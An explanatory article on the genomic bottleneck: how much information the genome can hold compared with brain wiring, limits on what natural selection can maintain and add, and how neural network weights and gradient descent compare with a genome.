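# The genomic bottleneck and its absence in directly trained neural networks

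## What is the genomic bottleneck?

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the small amount of information a genome can hold and the much larger amount in the brain wiring it gives rise to. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named it in 2019, though biologists had recognised it long before. Parents pass on their genes but not their brain wiring, so any behaviour that evolution has built into an animal has to fit into the genome as compact rules. Each animal grows from these rules and then learns the rest. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, do not have this bottleneck, because training adjusts their connections directly and engineers can copy the finished connections whole.

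### Genomes, brains and artificial networks

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a very long chain of chemical units called base pairs. Each base pair takes one of four forms, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A bit is the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question, so identifying one of the four letters takes two bits. Eight bits make a byte.

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals along a fibre called the axon. It passes them to other neurons at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength and change with experience. A brain's "wiring" here means which neurons connect and how strongly.

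An artificial neural network imitates this arrangement with arithmetic. Simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. The weights hold everything the network has learned. They normally start at random values, and training changes them. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes all the changes together. It then repeats the process with more examples. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In post-training, further examples and rewards shape how it behaves.

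Developers want a neural network to generalize, meaning that it performs well in situations it did not meet in training as well as on the training examples. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, illustrates the difficulty with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these points gives 10 as the next number. A curve with five adjustable parameters can pass through the same four points and give 42, or any other number. A system with too much freedom for its data can fit the training examples perfectly and still be wrong on new ones, so limiting its complexity sometimes helps.

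### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each, they hold 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about the size of an hour of streaming video. This is an upper limit on the information the genome can carry about the brain, because it assumes that every base pair is functional and the genome must also encode the rest of the body.

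Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ synapses. One way to record the wiring is to list, for every synapse, the neuron it connects to. Naming one of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the whole list takes 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording the strengths as well would take a few more bits per synapse.

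In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that specifying the wiring of the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, takes at least 10¹⁵ bits. They assume the cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons. Their estimate is about 100,000 to 1 million times as much information as the genome contains.

The mismatch depends on scale, and it does not arise in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs, so it can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits. Its nervous system has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which needs one bit for each ordered pair of neurons, or 302² ≈ 9 × 10⁴ bits in total. Recording connection strengths multiplies this by the number of bits per synapse, but the table would still fit easily in the genome.

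| | *C. elegans* | Human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10¹⁰ |
| Capacity of the genome | 2 × 10⁸ bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits |
| Explicit wiring | 9 × 10⁴ bits, times the bits per synapse | at least 10¹⁵ bits |
| Wiring as a multiple of the genome | about 1/2,000, times the bits per synapse | about 170,000 |

The worm's wiring is much the same from one animal to the next, as one would expect if the genome fixed it in detail. But the genome does not necessarily contain a table of connections just because it has room for one. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* (2008) reports that most of the worm's neurons connect to about half of the neurons within physical reach, and that this half is fairly constant. The paper then investigates which rules determine these connections.

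The figure for humans depends on how the wiring is encoded. A full table for the cortex, like the one that suits the worm, would have 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns and so need 10²⁰ bits, a size that *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) calls absurd as a practical matter. Nearly all the entries would be zero, so a list of only the existing connections is far shorter; *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* puts such a list at about 260 terabytes for the cortex. Any regularity in the wiring would allow an even shorter description. *Constructive connectomics* (2022), which gives 10 terabytes for a naive encoding of the mouse brain, warns that such encodings allow for far too many possible brains and therefore overestimate the information needed to specify a real one. These figures show that no explicit list of connections fits in the genome, but they don't establish how much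 information a brain actually contains, which is harder to determine.

### Rules in place of a list

If a list of connections cannot fit in the genome, the genome must specify rules for making them. The length of a rule need not depend on how many neurons follow it. The simplest example Shuvaev and colleagues use is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid whether there are a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. Zador concedes that a brain wired as a grid would probably not be very interesting. A slightly longer rule produces a richer pattern by giving each neuron one of two colours and letting it connect only to near neighbours of the opposite colour.

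Real nervous systems use something like the colours. Neurons carry proteins on their outer surface, and a growing axon makes its connections according to the proteins it meets. These markers work in combination, so ten of them, each either present or absent, can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of cell, and 37 would be enough to give every neuron in the human brain its own label. This matters because there are far fewer surface proteins than neurons. *Inverse expression of Ten3 and Lphn2 across the developing mouse brain* (2026) compares the brain's 10¹¹ neurons with about 20,000 protein-coding genes, of which fewer than about 3,000 make surface proteins. It mentions both combinations and graded amounts, in which cells carry more or less of one protein depending on their position, and different amounts lead to different partners.

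Labels save space in the genome only if a short rule, such as "connect where the markers match", determines which labels pair up. If each label could have any set of partners, the genome would have to list the pairings, and the saving would disappear. Repetition also saves space. Much of the cortex appears to consist of similar columns of cells, so the genome can reuse one description for many columns.

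A rule can also specify a network indirectly, by starting a search for it. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction can be short even though the resulting network is very complicated, because the search fills in the details. An inherited learning rule can work the same way, with experience filling in the details.

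Rules about neighbours and repeated modules explain orderly tissue fairly well, but Shuvaev and colleagues point out that these rules do not directly encode specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of a fox. They compressed trained artificial networks into much smaller codes to try to find out how a short code could carry such knowledge.

### What a newborn brain contains

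Although the genome is small, a newborn brain is not blank. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Zador's best example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels that differ greatly in length and complexity, and young fostered by mothers of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. They cannot have learned the pattern from the animals that raised them, so it must have come through the genome.

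He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect such behaviour. Two species might perform equally well as adults, but the young of one reach 98% of adult performance at birth, while the young of the other start at 50% and need a month of learning. More of the first species will survive that month, and its generations will be shorter, so it will displace the second. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better final performance, for instance where the surroundings change within a lifetime. An animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees and still have to learn where the fruit grows.

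Most abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and each cell becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time young rats explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to form maps is innate. The content of the maps is learned, since new ones form whenever the animal enters a new environment.

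An animal can inherit a great deal and still get most of the information in its adult brain from sources other than the genome. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* (2016) applies a theorem from data compression, that no construction can be more complex than the program and data that define it, and concludes that the brain must be far simpler than its vast wiring suggests. This seems right for the part that genes build unaided, but the theorem includes data as well as the program, and an animal's senses deliver data throughout its life. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives an idea of how much information could come in this way. If each of 10¹⁰ cortical neurons could make or withdraw synapses on just ten possible partners, those choices would store 10¹¹ bits, about 17 times the capacity of the entire genome. Chance during growth also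 adds information, since many developmental rules leave room for it, and even genetically identical animals will differ in the details.

Most of the detail in an adult brain probably comes from growth and experience, but much of what an animal does may still be innate, because the number of bits does not measure how much each bit matters. For example, a few bits of genetic information that make a mouse flee from a looming shadow can determine whether it lives long enough to learn.

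### From Sperry to Zador

The idea that chemical labels guide the wiring of the brain goes back to the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry. Berlucchi and Marzi (2024) recount in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* that when he began his research in the late 1930s, the prevailing hypothesis was that the nervous system starts as an essentially random network and that use and practice shape it into a working one. Sperry tested this in fish and amphibians by cutting the optic nerve, turning the eye in its socket and letting the nerve grow back. If practice shaped the connections, the animals should have learned to see correctly again. Instead, the fibres returned to their original targets in the brain, and frogs went on misjudging the position of what they saw by 180 degrees.

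Sperry (1963) proposed in *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections* that cells must carry "some kind of individual identification tags, presumably cytochemical in nature", an explanation he called chemoaffinity. *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code* (2025) quotes this phrase, then describes how to redirect neurons in a fly's smell circuit to new partners by changing their surface proteins. By 2025, biologists had identified many such tags. According to *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* (2017), the first found in the visual system that Sperry studied belonged to a family of proteins called ephrins.

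Sperry thought that in many regions the tags distinguished cells almost down to the single neuron. Later work supports a looser version. The 2017 review attributes coarse targeting to molecular cues, and *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (2017) notes that frogs can eventually correct their wiring, which Sperry did not realise. The looser version is also more consistent with the limited size of the genome, which in a large-brained animal has room for an address system that guides fibres to roughly the right place, but not for a separate instruction to every neuron.

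Zador turned this old puzzle about development into an argument about learning. Artificial networks of the time needed enormous numbers of labelled examples. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10⁷, as many as a child would collect by asking a question every second for about a year. Many researchers concluded that animals must have a better learning algorithm that had yet to be discovered. Zador argued that animals do not start from nothing. He described two nested optimization processes. The outer loop is evolution, which runs over generations with the number of offspring as the reward, and the inner loop is learning, which runs within one life. Training an artificial network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do for animals, so he suggested, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised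 learning".

Learning changes synapses directly, while evolution can change them only through the genome. Zador proposed that this constraint might be an advantage, because rules general enough to fit through the bottleneck might also be more likely to generalize. He could point to the similar wiring of the visual and auditory parts of the cortex, which suggests one basic circuit with many uses but does not test the proposal. He also noted that engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually carry over all or most of its weights, whereas an animal inherits nothing comparable. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-authored, later applied the idea to AI safety and described the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience.

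Writers on AI risk took up the bottleneck because several of their arguments draw on what happened when evolution produced humans. One of these arguments predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize widely but its alignment with human intentions does not. Such arguments assume that evolution and AI training are alike in the respects that matter. One difference between them is that evolution shapes brains through a small genome, and AI training has no such step.

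## Is the size of the genome what limits evolution?

Three kinds of limit could keep a genome from specifying a brain's wiring. Under a storage limit, the genome would have no room for further instructions. Under a maintenance limit, it would have room, but copying errors would spoil extra instructions faster than natural selection could remove the errors. Under a rate limit, selection would add instructions too slowly for the available room to matter. Writers on AI often conflate these limits, although they have different causes and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

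### Storage

Much of the human genome's 750 megabytes is junk DNA, meaning sequence that could change without harming the organism. In online debates about AI risk, some people cite this as an objection to the idea of a genomic bottleneck. They argue that the genome's length cannot be what limits evolution, because hundreds of megabytes of it are junk. If more inherited information had been worth having, they say, it would have replaced the junk long ago.

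Genome length limits some viruses, because their genome has to fit inside a rigid shell, but it does not limit humans in the same way. Human cells copy all their junk DNA every time they divide, so the burden of extra DNA must be bearable. Errors in junk do no harm, so selection does not have to remove them. A species may therefore carry a great length of junk and still be unable to keep the same length of meaningful DNA in working order.

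Estimates of the functional share usually count the DNA that selection has visibly preserved. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give less than 15% for humans (about 110 megabytes) and cite a 2014 paper by Rands and colleagues whose title puts the share at 8.2% (about 60 megabytes). These regions probably hold less information than that, because different sequences can do the same job. For example, many changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged. But Hledík and colleagues think the rest of the genome could hold considerable information in total, spread over sites where selection is too weak to detect.

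Only part of the functional DNA concerns the brain. In a chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, arrived at a figure of 7.5 megabytes for that part. "Let's say", he wrote, that 90% of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the remainder is code for wiring neurons, which leaves a hundredth of 750 megabytes. The first assumption is close to the estimates above. He gave no evidence for the second, and it seems hard to measure, since many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere in the body. If half of the functional DNA affected the wiring, that part would be between 30 and 56 megabytes. Yudkowsky later uses the 7.5 megabyte figure without the "let's say", but it is still a guess.

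The guess hardly affects the comparison with the brain. An explicit list of the cortex's connections would be about 170,000 times too long to fit in the whole genome and about 17 million times too long to fit in 7.5 megabytes.

### Maintenance

Every generation brings new copying errors. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, puts the rate in mammals at roughly 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, and a common estimate for humans is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. A child inherits two copies of the genome, each about 3.1 billion base pairs long. The expected number of new mutations is therefore

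2 × 3.1 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 74.

If every base had a function and every change to a functional base did harm, all 74 of a child's new mutations would be harmful. If 8% of the genome is functional, about 6 would be. U is the number of new harmful mutations per child.

The resulting loss of fitness in the population is the mutation load, and under simple assumptions it depends only on U. Suppose each harmful mutation lowers an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, and the effects multiply. A mutation then lasts about 1/s generations before selection removes it, so the average individual carries U/s of them. Someone with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)ᵏ relative to someone with none. The number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution, and averaging (1 − s)ᵏ over that distribution gives a mean fitness of e⁻ᵁ. This doesn't depend on s because milder mutations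 build up in greater numbers. With U = 6, people might carry 600 mutations that each reduce fitness by 1%, or 6,000 that each reduce it by 0.1%, and mean fitness would be about 0.0025 in both cases.

Taken literally, this means that a couple would need about 800 children for two to survive. With U = 74 they would need more than 10³². Humans don't have nearly that many children, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong even for a genome that is only 8% functional. The calculation may be wrong to assume that every change to functional DNA is harmful, and it may also treat fitness incorrectly.

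A common reply in the AI debates is that maintaining genetic information is not a bottleneck, because it requires a fixed fitness advantage per base. Each gene has to provide enough advantage to offset the errors in its own bases, and that threshold is the same whether the animal has a hundred other genes or a hundred thousand. The required advantage can still be large. A megabyte of inherited knowledge would take 4 million bases, which suffer about 0.05 mutations per copy in each generation. If every base mattered, the knowledge would have to raise fitness by roughly 5% to survive. Long instructions that help only a little will therefore decay.

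But parents have a finite number of children, which still limits how much of the genome selection can maintain. A couple with 20 children can lose nine in ten of them and still replace themselves. By the formula above, that allows U = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, enough to maintain about 3% of the genome.

In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky used a budget of this kind to derive a limit on the whole genome. He started from the rule "one mutation, one death", which says that each mutation eventually causes about one death, because severe mutations kill quickly and mild ones spread further before they kill. If a couple has 16 children and two survive, one in eight is selected, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. He took 1 bit per generation as typical of mammals, divided it by an error rate of 10⁻⁸, and concluded that a mammal can maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

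He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. In the simulation, each couple had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and found that the amount of information a population could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that now hosts the post, the flaw is that removing one mutation may take one death, but that death can remove many others too, because the individuals who die tend to carry more than their share.

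The wiki explains the inverse square as follows. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies between them by about √M. Eliminating the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about √M. Copying errors add μG mutations per generation, where G is the number of meaningful bases and μ is the error rate, so selection balances copying errors when μG ≈ √M. Since M cannot exceed G, the genome can grow until G is about 1/μ², or 10¹⁶ bases when μ is 10⁻⁸. With four children per couple, a population could sustain even 74 new harmful mutations per child if each person carried on the order of 10,000. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, and his later guess of 7.5 megabytes does not depend on it.

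Selection is never this perfect in real populations, because accidents and disease also kill animals with few mutations. But even imperfect selection removes the need for 800 children, because animals mostly compete with one another, and none of their rivals is free of mutations. In the population with an average of 600 mutations, each reducing fitness by 1%, the standard deviation is about 24 mutations. Someone with three standard deviations fewer mutations than average still carries more than 500 and leaves about twice the average number of offspring. The species has to produce enough young to allow for that twofold difference, not the 400-fold difference between an average person and one with no mutations. With U = 74 and each mutation reducing fitness by 0.1%, such a person would still have only slightly more than a twofold advantage. The exception is a mutation that kills regardless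 of competition, such as one that stops the heart from forming, because the species always needs extra births to make up for those deaths.

The reply that each bit requires a fixed amount of selection is therefore partly right. The number of offspring does limit how much information selection can maintain, but with sexual reproduction and competition the limit is much higher than the early calculations allowed. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites under very weak selection. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit at each site but 88 bits in total, with almost no loss of fitness. By their formula, a population of N individuals with mutation rate μ can maintain up to about N/μ bits per unit of variation in fitness. For N = 10⁴ and μ = 10⁻⁸ that is 10¹² bits, far more than the genome can store. They warn that strong selection, interactions between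 genes and the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together would all lower the figure, and they do not claim to know how much information any real genome contains. Organisms that reproduce without mixing their genes have a much lower limit, but nobody has shown that humans are close to theirs.

### Rate

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how improbable a result would be without selection. A result that chance would produce one time in 1,024 carries 10 bits. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better variant of a gene replaces a worse one. He estimated that evolution has accumulated about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, an average of about a fifth of a bit per year.

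*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit, first published in 1995. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species has gained one bit. When each couple has n children, his long-term limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is one bit if n is four. The brain shares this total with the immune system, the limbs and everything else, so he expects its part to be less than one bit.

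The number of bits gained by selection can differ from the number of bases changed. In the discussion under his 2007 post, Yudkowsky gave the example of a gene that is accidentally duplicated and then mutates a little, giving the animal two useful proteins. Selection has added only a few bits, but there are now twice as many bases to maintain.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result, which Worden describes in order to reject it. MacKay imagined a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and set fitness equal to the number of good ones. If G is 10,000 and the starting population is random, the average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives, which raises the average by about 40. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores much of the variation, so selection can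 raise the average again. The gain per generation is on the order of √G, while a population that varies only by mutation gains at most about one bit. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the size Worden uses for humans, MacKay's model allows a gain of some 10,000 bits per generation.

Some of the disagreement is about how to count bits. A random genome has a one-in-five chance of containing at least 5,040 good bits, so the first round of selection adds just over 2 bits by Kimura's definition. The difference between the two counts shrinks as selection continues. A genome in which all 10,000 bits are good would also carry 10,000 bits by Kimura's definition, and MacKay's population would approach that state within a few hundred generations.

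Worden mainly objects that real fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so their contributions multiply, and one broken enzyme can stop the chain. He says the same of brains, where a circuit works only if the right kinds of nerve cell connect. This is a good objection when the parts of a new organ are useless separately, but it is weaker for traits that depend on many genetic variants of small effect, which Hledík and colleagues describe as common. Multiplication alone does not undermine MacKay's case, since the simulation by Hledík and colleagues also multiplies small effects. Worden concedes that his derivation was not rigorous.

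Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound and explained why the older ones were so strict. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from their values without selection. The gain per generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size, C is the variation in fitness, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. The old limits lacked the factor N because they came from models without chance. In a finite population, a new variant that starts as a single copy spreads to everyone by chance alone with probability 1/N. Weak selection can raise that probability while the variant still spreads mostly by chance, which yields up to N bits per unit of C. Strong selection mostly makes the variant spread faster, which adds no information to the genome. In the extreme case, where only carriers of the variant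 reproduce, the yield falls to one bit per unit of C.

With an effective population of 10⁴ and a modest value of 0.03 for C, the bound is 2 × 10⁴ × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would fill a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and selection that changes direction undoes earlier gains.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, write that natural selection in hominids "could only learn a handful of information-theoretic bits per generation". They refer to mathematical bounds, but their note cites George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) for limits on how much complexity selection can maintain in organisms, rather than how fast it can add information. A handful of bits is too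 low as a ceiling on the rate, according to the bound that Hledík and colleagues proved, but it is plausible as a description of what happened. Yudkowsky observed in 2007 that species do not seem to gain thousands of bits per generation and that a dog is not obviously more complex than a dinosaur. These impressions agree with Kimura's estimate, but no source here reports a direct measurement for hominids.

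The difference adds up over time. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago, or 200,000 generations at 25 years each.

| Assumed gain per generation | Total over 200,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 1 bit (the older limit, with four children per couple) | 25 kilobytes |
| 5 bits (a "handful") | 125 kilobytes |
| 600 bits (the hypothetical case above) | 15 megabytes |

The last total is twice Yudkowsky's guess for all the code that wires the brain, while a few bits per generation gives less than 2% of that guess. These totals are for the whole body, not just the brain.

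### Which limit the argument about minds needs

The claim that evolution had to build brains from compact rules depends only on the genome being far smaller than a full description of the brain's wiring. This is true for any estimate of how much DNA is functional, and the claim does not depend on whether the genome has unused space.

Each generation must relearn what its parents knew because parents do not pass on their brain wiring and selection adds information to the genome slowly. A skilled maker of stone tools cannot pass the skill to a child through the genes. Mutations that favour the right movements would have to arise and then spread, and Yudkowsky estimates that even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to do so. In a thousand years, or 40 generations, selection would add 25 bytes at 5 bits per generation and 3 kilobytes at 600. Both amounts are tiny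 compared with the estimated 10¹¹ bits that a cortex could store in its choice of synapses, so the argument holds whether Worden or MacKay is closer to the true rate.

Given enough time, selection can make demanding skills innate, which is why newborn colts can walk. Human babies take about a year to walk, although their ancestors have walked upright for millions of years, so slow selection is not the only reason an animal may have to learn a skill. Some skills may be of too little use at birth for selection to make them innate.

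## What takes the place of the genome when a neural network is trained?

Nothing in AI training matches the genome exactly. Selection changes the genome, children inherit it and brains grow from it, but in AI these roles are filled by different things. Writers have compared the genome with a network's weights, with the computer code that trains the network, and with a language model's weights after pretraining. AI has no genomic bottleneck if the genome's counterpart is the weights, but a severe one if it is the code.

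### Three possible counterparts

The comparison between the genome and a network's weights starts from the fact that evolution and gradient descent are both automatic searches. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes each as an "outer" algorithm that edits an "inner" one. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is gradient descent, and the inner one is the network that takes in the screen image and outputs moves. In human evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection, and the inner one is how the brain works.

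This comparison is useful for asking how much information each search can gather and store, but less so for asking what that information does. A genome has to build a brain that then learns for years, while the weights are already the finished connections. The searches also differ in scope. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that selection can try out different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a structure that engineers have fixed.

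Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code for training and running the network. Training then corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime, and the trained network to the way an adult thinks and acts. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution. On this view, it is fair to compare an adult brain with a finished set of weights, and AI has a bottleneck of its own. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that specifying an untrained network requires only its architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections) and a random seed (the number from which a computer generates the starting weights). Everything else in the trained network has to come from training. The comparison fails for inheritance, because engineers can copy trained weights into the next model.

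Byrnes was arguing about how people would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. He thought automated search was best for making very complicated things that take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he expected people to design them by hand, as they had designed all the well-known ones. He acknowledged a possible exception in the language model GPT-3, which gradient descent had given the ability, in a sense, to learn from a passage in its early layers and apply the result in later ones. He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI, because GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, whereas a person's brain keeps changing throughout a conversation.

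If a pretrained model can still learn, its weights also resemble a genome in that they act as an innate prior, making some things easier to learn than others. Post-training, or whatever the model learns from the text in its context, then corresponds to an animal's experience. The comparison is weaker for the prior's origin, because pretrained weights come from training on a vast amount of text, which is more like a long education than like ancestry.

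| Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of an animal's learning | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Whatever the finished network learns in use | Evolution and gradient descent as searches |
| Code, architecture and reward function | The whole of training | An adult brain and the finished weights |
| Pretrained weights | Post-training and learning in use | What a newborn animal and a pretrained model start with |

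### One step of gradient descent

A very small network might have only two weights, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so for the inputs 1 and 3 its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 0.9² = 0.81. The gradient is the list of rates at which this error changes as each weight changes. For each weight, the rate is 2 × (1.1 − 2) times that weight's input, which gives −1.8 and −5.4. Raising either weight would therefore reduce the error, and raising the second would reduce it three times as fast. The computer changes each weight by a small fraction of its rate, here a hundredth, in the direction that reduces the error. The weights become 0.518 and 0.254, the output rises to 1.28, and the squared error falls to 0.52.

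A language model does the same with billions of weights and a more complicated formula. Its text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its error depends on the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a model that assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001% after "The sky is". The gradient shows how much each weight contributed to this mistake, and the step strengthens the connections that favoured "blue".

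Working out all these separate corrections takes surprisingly little arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret* counts one multiplication and one addition per weight to run a network, and two more of each to work out the corrections. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network on the same text, however many weights there are. Natural selection provides no such separate corrections, because an animal's number of offspring is a single result for its whole genome and does not show which of its thousands of genetic variants helped or harmed it.

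Each step overwrites the old weights, and the last set is the file that engineers copy.

A training step that makes 8 billion corrections still cannot add more information than its batch of text contains. The corrections follow entirely from the old weights, the training program and the batch, so anyone who has the old weights and the program can reproduce every correction from the batch. In the models that Finzi and colleagues discuss, each token carries about 3 bits of surprise on average. A batch of a million tokens can therefore add at most about 3 million bits, or about 0.0004 bits for each of 8 billion weights.

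Much of that surprise is also useless. Patel gives the example of "Bob's favorite color is", whose ending even a better model could not predict. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a network could learn from 5 billion tokens of different kinds of data when it saw each token once. It learned little from trivial repetition or from random strings, even though random strings are full of information in the technical sense. It learned more from images and most from text.

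### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of a weight by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Nothing in such a sequence helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can beat chance only by memorising. If X is the data and H(X) is the number of bits needed to write it down, then the amount memorised is

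H(X) − H(X | model),

which is the number of bits that someone who has the model saves when writing down the same data. They trained models on larger and larger datasets until this saving stopped growing. On average it levelled off at 3.51 bits per weight when the computer stored each weight in 16 bits, and at 3.83 when it used 32. They summarise the result as about 3.6. Most of the space that a weight takes up on disk therefore holds nothing that the model can use to recall its data.

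At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, can hold 182 gigabytes. These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the capacity measurements had 6.86 million weights. The ratio of a model's capacity to the genome's also depends on which figure one uses for the genome.

| Figure for the human genome | 8 billion weights (3.6 GB) | 405 billion weights (182 GB) |
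|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, 750 MB | 4.8 times as much | 243 times as much |
| Functional DNA, 60 to 110 MB | 33 to 60 times | about 1,700 to 3,000 times |
| Yudkowsky's guess for brain wiring, 7.5 MB | 480 times | about 24,000 times |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares one maximum capacity with another. The other two rows exaggerate the difference because they compare the most a network could hold with what a genome may actually contain. It would be fairer to compare the functional DNA with the information a trained network actually contains, which is usually less than the network's capacity.

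Other experiments give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and the lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on models that memorised invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method like that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. At that rate, 8 billion weights would hold 0.8 gigabytes, almost the same as the human genome. The largest models can therefore almost certainly hold far more information than the genome, but it is uncertain whether an 8-billion-weight model can.

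Evolution and training differ more clearly in how fast they add information. The model with 6.86 million weights stored 27 million bits of random data. At 5 bits per generation, human ancestors would have gained about a million bits since they split from the chimpanzee line, so one training run of a tiny network would have stored 27 times as much. At the hypothetical rate of 600 bits per generation, they would have gained more than this network stored, but less than a network with 50 million weights could store.

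### Simplicity without a hard limit

Large language models still have to compress their training text. Morris and colleagues cite an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight. Its capacity of 3.6 bits per weight is about 1/500 of a bit per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text. When the researchers trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace them with more general patterns. This is close to what Zador suggested the genome does for animals. But the limit depends on the ratio of data to weights, and developers can loosen it by building a larger network.

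A second pressure comes from the training process itself. Many functions can fit the same examples, as the straight line and the curve both fit 2, 4, 6, 8. Training tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. According to Finzi and colleagues, a language model learns word frequencies and grammar first, then facts and relations, and then more abstract patterns. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* accepts that gradient descent has some simplicity bias but argues that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly.

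Researchers can test how simple a trained network is by trying to compress it. A good compression also limits how far the network's performance on its training data can be due to luck. There are at most 2ᴸ different models with a description of L bits. If L is small, there are few models to choose from, and it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large number of examples by chance. For n independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, the standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

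true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Suppose a model can be described in 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples. With δ = 0.01, its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. If the shortest known description were a million bits, the formula would allow a gap of 186 points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound would guarantee nothing, and is called "vacuous".

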